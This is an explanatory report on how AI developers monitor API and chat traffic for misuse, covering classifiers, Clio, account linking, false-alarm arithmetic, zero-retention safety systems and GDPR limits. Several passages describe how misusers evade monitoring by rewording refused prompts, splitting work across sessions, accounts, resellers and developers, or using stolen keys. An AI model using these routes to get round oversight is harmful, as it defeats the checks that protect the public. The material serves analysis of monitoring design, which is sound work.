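At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out which risks from its models it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. As with the pollution targets in Responsible Care, each company sets its own threshold. The commitments contain no penalty for breaking them.

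In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Free riding makes this kind of promise the hardest to keep, because the company that pauses loses customers and time while everyone shares any safety benefit, and a competitor that continues may cancel much of that benefit. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it, but the change shows how little a voluntary commitment binds the company that made it.

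Sharing information is a much smaller burden for a company. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer discovers a new way to get round refusals, the others can fix the same weakness. Voluntary cooperation probably works best here, since each member gains from taking part. The arrangement is still much looser than the electronic logs that pharmacies use to check each sale against a buyer's purchases elsewhere.

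OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on misuse they have detected, including fraud, hacking and propaganda. The reports are useful to other companies' security staff, and they show that a developer can learn a good deal about how its models are used when it looks. But each company chooses which cases to describe, so readers cannot tell how many similar cases there were.

Developers have disclosed much less about ordinary use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 questions about what they made public. They scored lowest on the group of questions about effects on the world, averaging 11%. No developer published a usage report or said which industries or countries its model affected, and none offered people a way to seek redress. Only three gave even a rough idea of how many applications used their models. Developers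 have published more since then, but in the index's 2025 edition, use and impact after release were still among the subjects they were least open about.

The 2023 scores also cast doubt on the idea that developers disclose little because they can't see much of how their models are used. Developers that kept their models on their own servers scored 43% on all the questions about downstream matters, which included usage policies and distribution. Those that released their weights scored 49%, although they had far less control over what people did with the models. Some of what developers see is confidential, but they could publish totals by industry or country without identifying anyone.

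### Programmes with consequences

Responsible Care also changed how its members dealt with outsiders. Nash describes interviews at 16 chemical companies, where the most significant common change was that employees became more involved with the local community. All 16 also began to demand more of their distributors, the firms that store and deliver their products. They audited the distributors' safety, asked for written procedures and often sent inspectors. A few companies stopped using distributors that fell short.

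The distributors grew tired of facing a different inspector from each supplier, so their trade association set up a common programme with outside checks. Unlike the manufacturers' association, it expelled members, three in 1995 and nine more later, when companies refused to let auditors visit. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for a more thorough inspection of distributors that handled the most hazardous chemicals. Its inspectors checked how workers actually unloaded the trucks as well as the written procedure. Nash had no data on whether these measures reduced pollution or accidents, so there is evidence that conduct changed, but not yet that harm fell.

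Distributors took part because they would otherwise have lost business. Nash concluded that such codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. A model developer has similar power over the businesses that build on its API, since it can inspect how they look for misuse and cut off those whose checks are inadequate. It loses that power once it publishes a model's weights, whatever the licence requires. The arrangement also does not specify who checks the developer.

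After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research describing it as highly successful. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the Institute. Twice, the Institute gave the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little competition on price, which made cooperation easier than it was for chemical manufacturers.

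Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and the voluntary commitments they made in Seoul have no regulator behind them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has one, because companies sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. King and Lenox suspected that programmes like Responsible Care need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know what its members are doing. A regulator, an auditor or a campaign group could fill this role, but the certification studies suggest that each would need more information than a company's written procedures provide.

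Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because American law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish how often people misuse their models. If one developer's safeguards halved the fraud committed with its model and another's did nothing, outsiders could not reliably tell the two apart.

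## How developers monitor API and chat traffic

Developers know more about misuse than they publish, because they monitor the traffic on their own servers. Usage monitoring means inspecting requests, responses and account behaviour, manually or with software, to find misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have described dozens of cases that they found and stopped, so developers can detect some downstream misuse, but it is much harder to establish how much they miss.

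*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) first set out how a company could look for misuse of the AI services it runs for customers. Cloud companies were then selling ready-made services, such as translation and face recognition, that anybody could start using with a few clicks. They charged per request, so they already recorded how many requests of each kind a customer sent. The paper proposed searching these records, and if necessary the images and results, for warning signs. For example, a customer that looks for the same face in pictures from many places may be tracking somebody, and one that looks for placards as well as faces may be watching protests.

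A company can write such rules only for misuse it has thought of. To find other kinds, Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing a customer's behaviour with its own past behaviour and with that of other customers, much as security software looks for intruders on a network. They warned that an unusual pattern justifies a closer look but does not prove misuse. They did not test how much misuse their proposed design would catch.

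### From request to ban

Developers now do much of what Javadi and colleagues proposed. Their first source of information is account data, such as a user's email address, payment card, IP address and hours of activity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company searches this data for signs that somebody is reselling access or using Claude from a country it does not serve. Account data alone is weak evidence, because many honest people hide their location or use a throwaway email address.

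Classifiers check requests as they arrive. A classifier scores each text for how likely it is to involve, say, weapons, and the developer chooses the threshold score for acting. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also more innocent requests. Above the threshold, the developer can block the reply, or allow it and flag the conversation for later review. A classifier also covers only the risks it was designed to detect. Anthropic built its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let through most of the work of two researchers using Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins.

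Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so developers also analyse stored traffic. One group in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In another case, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Developers cannot run this kind of search on accounts with zero data retention.

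Investigators next look for other accounts run by the same people, which may share servers or reuse the same unusual instructions. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Anthropic also traced nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, and on their own would have given investigators no reason to act. But investigators who link accounts too readily will ban innocent people who happen to share a server.

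People usually have to judge the harder cases. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Similar research could lead to better vaccines, but human reviewers noticed that the work would take place at a military research institute and investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

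The developer can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. Anthropic sometimes asks suspicious users to prove their identity and bans those who fail. It also uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and, where relevant, shares the information with governments and other companies, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Bans often don't last. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days. A ban also doesn't warn anyone outside the company. Before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account without telling the police.

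### How Clio groups conversations

Reading stored conversations one at a time is slow and intrusive. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a tool it introduced in December 2024 for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and puts neighbouring summaries into groups.
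3. A model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for it, such as "writing product descriptions for online shops". Clio drops groups that come from too few users, because a description of a very small group might identify someone.
4. A model sorts the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Clio lets an analyst see what people are using Claude for, and roughly how often, without opening a conversation. This makes it useful for finding misuse that nobody had thought to look for. In one case, it led Anthropic to a network of accounts producing spam to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts used similarly structured prompts.

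Clio has also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers, which had flagged job seekers working on their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. For safety investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace a group of similar conversations back to the accounts involved, which gives those users less privacy than Clio's ordinary reports do. Clio is less suited to finding a lone attacker, because one person's conversations will probably end up in a large group of similar, innocent ones, or in a group so small that Clio drops it.

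### What monitoring has found

The developers' reports give the most detail on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic banned an account that it traced to a French advertising agency. The agency had used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. In September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, a sign of coordination. Few real people seem to have read the sites' articles.

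Other cases began with a tip. A research group called All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose content was already airing daily on a local radio station. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who was generating political tweets in batches of 50, though these apparently reached no real audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a probably Russian account, identified with help from Meta, that wrote articles about African politics. By the time OpenAI banned it, African news sites had published many articles under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist.

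OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts led investigators to a much larger operation built around a supposed expert community in Israel. The operation had reached relatively small audiences.

Fraud had usually done more harm by the time developers stopped it. OpenAI banned a network, very probably in Cambodia, that used a chatbot and human staff to entice Indonesian men into paying for nonexistent dates. The network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Some of the scammers had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer", but the report does not explain how OpenAI first noticed the network.

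A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the available partners. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 fake personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The company had already encountered romance scams, and the fraud cases it listed in August 2025 included a bot for running them (Anthropic, 2025).

The most serious losses came from cyberattacks, and Anthropic does not say how it first noticed most of these. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group broke into one software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. A French-speaking activist got into the systems of at least 14 political and related organisations and took about 140,000 records that included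 people's political opinions. In each case the ban came after the theft, and nobody can say how many further thefts it prevented, if any.

Large networks of false accounts are easier to detect because of their size. Most of the networks in Anthropic's report were used for distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing a competitor, but if its figures are even roughly right, a developer can detect misuse on this scale and still take a long time to stop it.

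### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even a very accurate classifier will be wrong most of the times it flags a conversation. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That gives 99 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so only about 1% of the flags are correct.

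More generally, if a share *p* of conversations is harmful, and the classifier catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When harmful conversations are this rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful conversations. Raising *s*, the share of harmful conversations flagged, from 99% to 100% adds one correct flag. Cutting *f*, the share of harmless conversations flagged, from 0.1% to 0.01% removes 9,000 wrong flags, though only about 9% of the remaining flags are correct.

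If the developer banned every flagged user, it would ban about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. If staff instead read every flagged conversation, at five minutes each, the review would take about 840 hours, or roughly five months for one full-time employee. If they recognised 95% of the harmful conversations and misjudged 1% of the harmless ones, they would confirm 94 flags correctly and 100 wrongly. More than half of the resulting bans would still be mistakes, and staff would have read about 10,000 harmless conversations.

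A cheaper arrangement is to have a slower, more accurate model check the flagged conversations before staff do. Suppose this model passes on 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, and staff then review those as accurately as before.

| Stage | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
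| After the classifier | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| After the second model | 94 | about 200 | 32% |
| After staff review | 89 | about 2 | 98% |

The staff now have about 25 hours of reading instead of 840, and almost all the conversations they confirm are harmful. But the developer pays to run the second model, and 11 of the 100 harmful conversations are missed, compared with six when staff read every flag.

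These error rates are invented. Results in practice would probably be worse, because the calculation assumes that each stage errs independently. If the classifier wrongly flags a lecturer's question about malware, the second model and the reviewer may well flag it too. Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's February report gives error rates for the company's detectors or the cost of review.

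Counting flags by account can make a weak classifier much more useful. If the classifier has only a 20% chance of flagging each of the fraudster's forty draft emails, a developer that investigates accounts with three or more flags has a more than 99% chance of investigating him. An innocent user with forty conversations and a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each has about a one in 100,000 chance of being investigated. This again assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but the lecturer may ask about malware every week and be falsely flagged repeatedly. If the fraudster opens forty accounts and writes one email from each, no account can reach three flags unless the developer links them.

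A tip from outside helps because it directs the search to accounts where misuse is more common. If Meta points OpenAI to a group of accounts in which one conversation in 100 is harmful, about 91% of the original classifier's flags will be correct, even though the classifier itself hasn't improved. This may be why outside leads appear so often in the published cases, and it is a good reason for companies to exchange them.

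### What the published cases leave out

A developer's reports can include only the misuse it noticed, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it says these were a subset of its bans, for which it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases. If the number rises from one report to the next, the cause may be more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

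The reports contain some evidence of monitoring failures. When a developer opens an investigation because of a tip, its own systems probably missed the activity or did not flag it as urgent. Anthropic also acknowledges that in one case of Chinese state surveillance, Claude complied with requests over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

A developer could try to estimate how much misuse it misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag, but because misuse is rare, the sample would have to be very large. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example had missed 50 of the 100 harmful conversations. Staff would have to read about 200,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one of those 50. At five minutes each, that would take over 16,000 hours.

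A more practical method would be for the developer to have testers imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many attempts its monitoring catches. The developer could also check tips from outsiders against its own records. If outsiders reported 20 accounts and the developer had already flagged 15 of them, its systems would catch perhaps three-quarters of the misuse that outsiders notice. Neither method would reveal misuse that nobody has thought of, but developers could publish both figures without exposing any customer, and outsiders would learn more from them than from another set of case studies.

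### What a single developer cannot see

Many harmful projects consist of requests that each look innocent. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotations and prepare tender documents, all routine tasks for the job. The work was harmful because it routed goods around European export controls to Russian government and defence customers. In the dating-app case, Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no conversation revealed that the users believed they were talking to real people. Better classifiers would help little in such cases because the evidence is not in the text of any one exchange.

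People also split their work between AI companies. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more and more of the people OpenAI banned seemed to be using several AI models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human staff, and another model to edit pictures, so each company could see only its own part of the work.

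A refusal by one developer may achieve little. In October 2025 a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found matching posts online, most of which had attracted almost no attention. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user came back, and a more careful user would have had the report polished elsewhere.

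When a business sends all its customers' requests through one API key without user codes, the developer cannot tell those customers apart. Some businesses exist to hide their customers from developers. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

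Some end users don't know which developer's model is answering them. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 Moonshot customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Stolen API keys also hide who the user is, and the French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month. Blocking a stolen key stops the thief but may also shut down the key owner's product.

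Much of an influence operation may involve no AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives secretly controlled. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. OpenAI could close only the operatives' ChatGPT accounts, not the centre itself.

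Developers also have trouble finding out what harm resulted. Anthropic can often see an influence operation while its organisers are still preparing it, before any social media company could. Once the material is online, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies' data. In the Cambodian dating fraud, OpenAI's main evidence of the losses was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. These messages suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their supervisors.

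Occasionally users reveal the outcome themselves. Anthropic inferred that a test launch by the rocket engineers in Yemen had failed, because they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on behalf of the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system runs on local models in Mali, so the ban does not affect it.

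## Detecting misuse without reading customers' data

Anthropic could connect the Yemeni rocket engineers' sessions only because it had stored them, and many business customers do not want a developer to store theirs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across sessions without letting the developer's staff read the conversations. Neither company's announcement includes figures on how much misuse its system catches.

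### Why businesses want nothing kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms hold a lot of information about other people. When a bank lets a new supplier store some of it, the bank has to notify its customers and update its contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. If a reviewer at Anthropic opened such a document to clear up a false alarm, the customer could be in trouble even though nobody had misused anything.

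Stored conversations can also end up in court. A lawsuit with the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million users' chats, according to the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Litigation can therefore override a developer's promise to delete data after 30 days. For this reason, Axoflow's *privacy map for claude gpt gemini 2026*, a software company's guide for businesses, recommends zero data retention, which leaves no stored conversations for a court to demand.

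### What a check of single requests misses

Developers can check each request as it passes through, even for zero-retention customers, but this can miss misuse spread across conversations. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described this problem to reporters, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer could have good reason to ask either question, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

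Checking requests one at a time also misses someone who keeps rewording a forbidden prompt. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

No system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research pointed out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication 电脑商情在线. Somebody therefore has to keep some record of the earlier conversations, though not necessarily the full text. For one of its own models, Google Cloud reserves the right to create "anonymized shingles" from customers' traffic. A shingle is normally a short run of consecutive words. The request "please write an invoice reminder for Mr Jones" contains six three-word shingles, and five of them also occur in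 the same request about Mr Smith. Comparing shingles takes little computation and can spot hundreds of variations on one prompt. It would not connect Houze's two questions, which might share hardly any words.

### From June to November 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* referred customers to a technical white paper on these controls. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms still felt unable to adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In an August risk report, Anthropic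 predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might cost the company business, but called the rule essential.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to let customers keep zero data retention on its most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

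Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Anthropic still said that somebody must keep the conversations for a while, but it now let the customer do so. The 30-day rule remains the default for these models and has covered Fable 5.2 since 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

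Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option if a customer misuses it, and classifiers still check each request in real time. But for these customers, Anthropic is going without the monitoring across requests that it called essential in August. It may have judged that large, regulated companies pose little risk, or that losing them would hurt its business too much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

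Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened a public beta for eligible customers on 23 November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow.

OpenAI's progress is harder to establish. In August it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers, including Microsoft and Databricks, and planned to start a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence, a set of privacy products for businesses, on 29 September. By late November OpenAI's website listed Private Safety Processing as part of this set, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, 2026). A second product, Private Inference, was in an early test with a small group of customers and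 had no published price.

It is unclear whether the white paper ever appeared, and 凤凰网 does not mention one. The Next Web noted in August that without the paper, outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim that the system finds patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them.

### The two systems at work

Suppose an employee's login at a bank is used over several days to ask Houze's questions about one payment program.

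Under OpenAI's system, the bank's prompts and the model's responses stay on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the bank's side holds. Automated systems examine related conversations together. If they detect a risk, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high". OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate the alert using its own records and can send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

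With Anthropic's system, the bank can keep the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen logins. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The bank can feed the Safety Case into the software its security team already uses. The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

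Who runs the search for misuse depends on how the bank buys the model. Wells Fargo, which helped to shape the system, says it keeps custody of its data while "Anthropic operates the detection". On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. Customers can also separately choose storage in their own account, their own encryption keys and fully automated review.

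In August, before Anthropic's announcement, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI in one respect by sending its alerts to the customer. Its announcement leaves unclear how much Anthropic learns about an alert if the customer never reports back.

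### What encryption and attestation prove

Encryption with customer-held keys protects stored data. A thief who copies the files, or a storage company employee who opens them, sees only scrambled text. But software cannot ordinarily search scrambled text for signs of a cyberattack, so the monitoring system has to unscramble the conversations first. Holding the keys does not let the customer verify what happens to the conversations after that.

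Confidential computing is meant to cover this gap. The processor runs a program in a sealed-off part of its memory that the computer's owner and administrators cannot read. Remote attestation lets a customer check that the computer at the other end works this way and is running the right program. The chip signs a statement about the hardware and the software it has loaded.

In *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), a small company describes how its journal app asks the company's server for signed evidence before sending any of the user's journal. The app checks the signature of AMD, the processor's maker, and a signed record of the software that the machine started, along with similar evidence from Nvidia for the graphics chip. It compares the results with built-in values and sends nothing if any check fails. Because those values are part of the open-source app on the user's device,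 the company cannot change what the app accepts without openly releasing a new version.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program keeps prompts private. A program that forwarded every prompt to the developer could still pass attestation. Somebody has to read the code to rule this out, and that is often impossible. *OpenPcc* (2026), a technical paper, describes Google's system as hard to verify because its code is closed, and a white paper from Anthropic as only a high-level overview. It describes Apple's system as the most advanced. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whatever monitoring for abuse runs alongside the model.

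A misuse monitor is harder to open to inspection than a journal app. Publishing its classifiers would help attackers practise against them. The developer also has to update the classifiers often, and every update changes the value that customers check. Customers could approve each new version themselves, but a known weakness would stay open until they did. Alternatively, they could rely on an independent auditor to inspect the code in confidence. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

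Confidential computing could still be very useful for monitoring. A sealed program could decrypt the conversations, search them and release only an alert. Evidence from the system could let the customer confirm that only this program had seen the text. The developer could use the same evidence to confirm that the customer had not switched the monitor off, which an ordinary program on the customer's machines could not prove. The evidence would not show either of them how often the monitor is wrong.

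### What the cloud companies keep

Customers who buy a model through a cloud company are subject to that company's monitoring too. The rules differ by model as well as by company, as the published terms of AWS and Google Cloud show.

| Cloud company and model | Content stored | Human review | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Terms mention only automated analysis | Eligible customers, on request |
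| AWS: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | Customers eligible for Anthropic's new system, until 31 December 2026 |
| Google Cloud: Google's standard models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff, if flagged | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | Customers with a master agreement, from human review only |
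| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos; OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | Projects that the model's developer approves |

Microsoft sets data retention for Claude by subscription. According to Anthropic, a Foundry customer with zero data retention must open a separate subscription to use the models covered by the 30-day rule.

Whether Google exempts a customer from human review depends largely on the type of contract. Google's staff may read flagged prompts from customers that accepted the standard online terms, while customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. Google may know these customers better, but the agreement does not make their employees less likely to misuse a model. The exemption even applies to Gemini 4 Argon's "Cyber Permissive" version, whose name suggests that it refuses fewer requests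 about hacking.

The terms also stretch the meaning of zero data retention. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon logs meet zero-retention standards for customers with master agreements, because the logs sit in the customer's own environment and Google's staff do not review them. But the logs are kept for up to 30 days and are not encrypted with the customer's own keys. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for systems in which the customer keeps the content. A business that wants nobody to keep its conversations should therefore ask who stores them and who holds the encryption keys.

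Cloud companies have an advantage over developers when a user divides a project between different developers' models. If the project is divided between Claude and GPT, Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only part of it, but if the user runs both models on Google Cloud, Google logs both parts. Google's terms restrict these logs to monitoring for abuse, and comparing them would seem to fit that purpose. It is unclear from the terms whether Google does this.

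### Hard cases for both designs

Stolen logins are the easiest case, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as the developer does. The French-speaking activist who used only stolen keys for a month might have been stopped sooner if the keys' owners had received alerts. A bank, unlike Anthropic, can check whether the employee was at work when the requests arrived. Anthropic's design suits this case well, provided somebody at the bank reads the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has a security team on duty at night, but a small law firm probably doesn't. A thief who has broken into both the customer's Claude account and its cloud account might also be able to delete the evidence.

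Anthropic's design works least well when the customer is the wrongdoer. If the French advertising agency that ran some 70 fake news sites had used such a system, the alerts would have gone to the agency. Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding which organisations are eligible, and a well-known bank is less likely than an unknown start-up to be a front for criminals. But a respectable company can still have a corrupt department, and its security team may report to the managers responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it without the customer's agreement.

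That signal contains very little information, which makes false alarms more troublesome. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations, two automated stages left staff with 94 harmful conversations and about 200 harmless ones. If each came from a different customer and staff could not read any of them, a developer that restricted every flagged account would be wrong about two times in three. It could act only on severe or repeated alerts, but some repeated alerts come from honest security testers. It could also ask the customer, as AWS and Google already do when they suspect abuse. An honest customer could then clear itself by sharing the conversation, but it chose zero data retention to avoid doing that, and a law firm may have no right to share it.

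Customers can resolve false alarms much more easily under Anthropic's design, since their own staff are already allowed to read the text. But Anthropic learns less from its mistakes, because it has promised not to train its models or classifiers on this data. A classifier that keeps flagging one bank's routine security tests may go on doing so at other banks, unless customers' reports are detailed enough for Anthropic to correct it. Honest customers have some reason to write detailed reports, because they want fewer false alarms, but a dishonest customer can report that every alert was false.

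Courts may find it harder to get evidence. Suppose a company's employee uses a model to write the invoice scam described earlier, and a victim sues. The developer has no copy of the emails, so the victim has to ask the employer for them. If the employer keeps only a rolling window of recent traffic, the emails may be gone before the victim notices the missing money. The employer may also be a defendant, in which case it would control the evidence against it. Gogia described OpenAI's system as a way to detect misuse, not a forensic record, and thought that zero data retention moved the investigative work to the customer without reducing it.

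The victim might also want to know whether the developer had any warning. OpenAI could answer from its own records if it kept the alerts it received, but Anthropic might have only what the employer chose to report. Both companies could record the date, category and severity of each alert, and what they did about it, and keep those records for several years. The records would reveal very little about the customer's business but would let a court judge how the developer responded.

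## What the law lets a developer read and when it must report

The systems that Anthropic and OpenAI designed in 2026 leave conversations in the customer's possession, partly because the law limits who may read them. Other laws require companies to report certain things they find. Legislators wrote most of these rules for telephone companies, email services and banks, so it is often unclear how they apply to a chatbot.

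### Reading conversations under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it, searching it and showing it to staff. The company needs one of six lawful bases to do any of this. Consent works badly for monitoring because users can withdraw it, and those committing fraud would do so. A contract with the user covers only what the company must do to provide the service. The most natural basis for detecting misuse is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, a developer must have a genuine interest, use no more data than it needs, and check that the user's interests and rights do not outweigh that interest.

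The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests, so a classifier that looks for scam emails would probably pass the legitimate-interests test. A developer whose staff read a thousand random conversations a day would have more trouble passing if software could do the same job. The test therefore favours developers' usual practice of having software check everything and people read what it flags.

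The GDPR requires a further justification for processing data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, and people tell chatbots about all of these. It is unsettled which of the permitted justifications, if any, would cover a classifier that scans every message. Companies may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it, so even a list of users banned for suspected fraud could be hard to justify.

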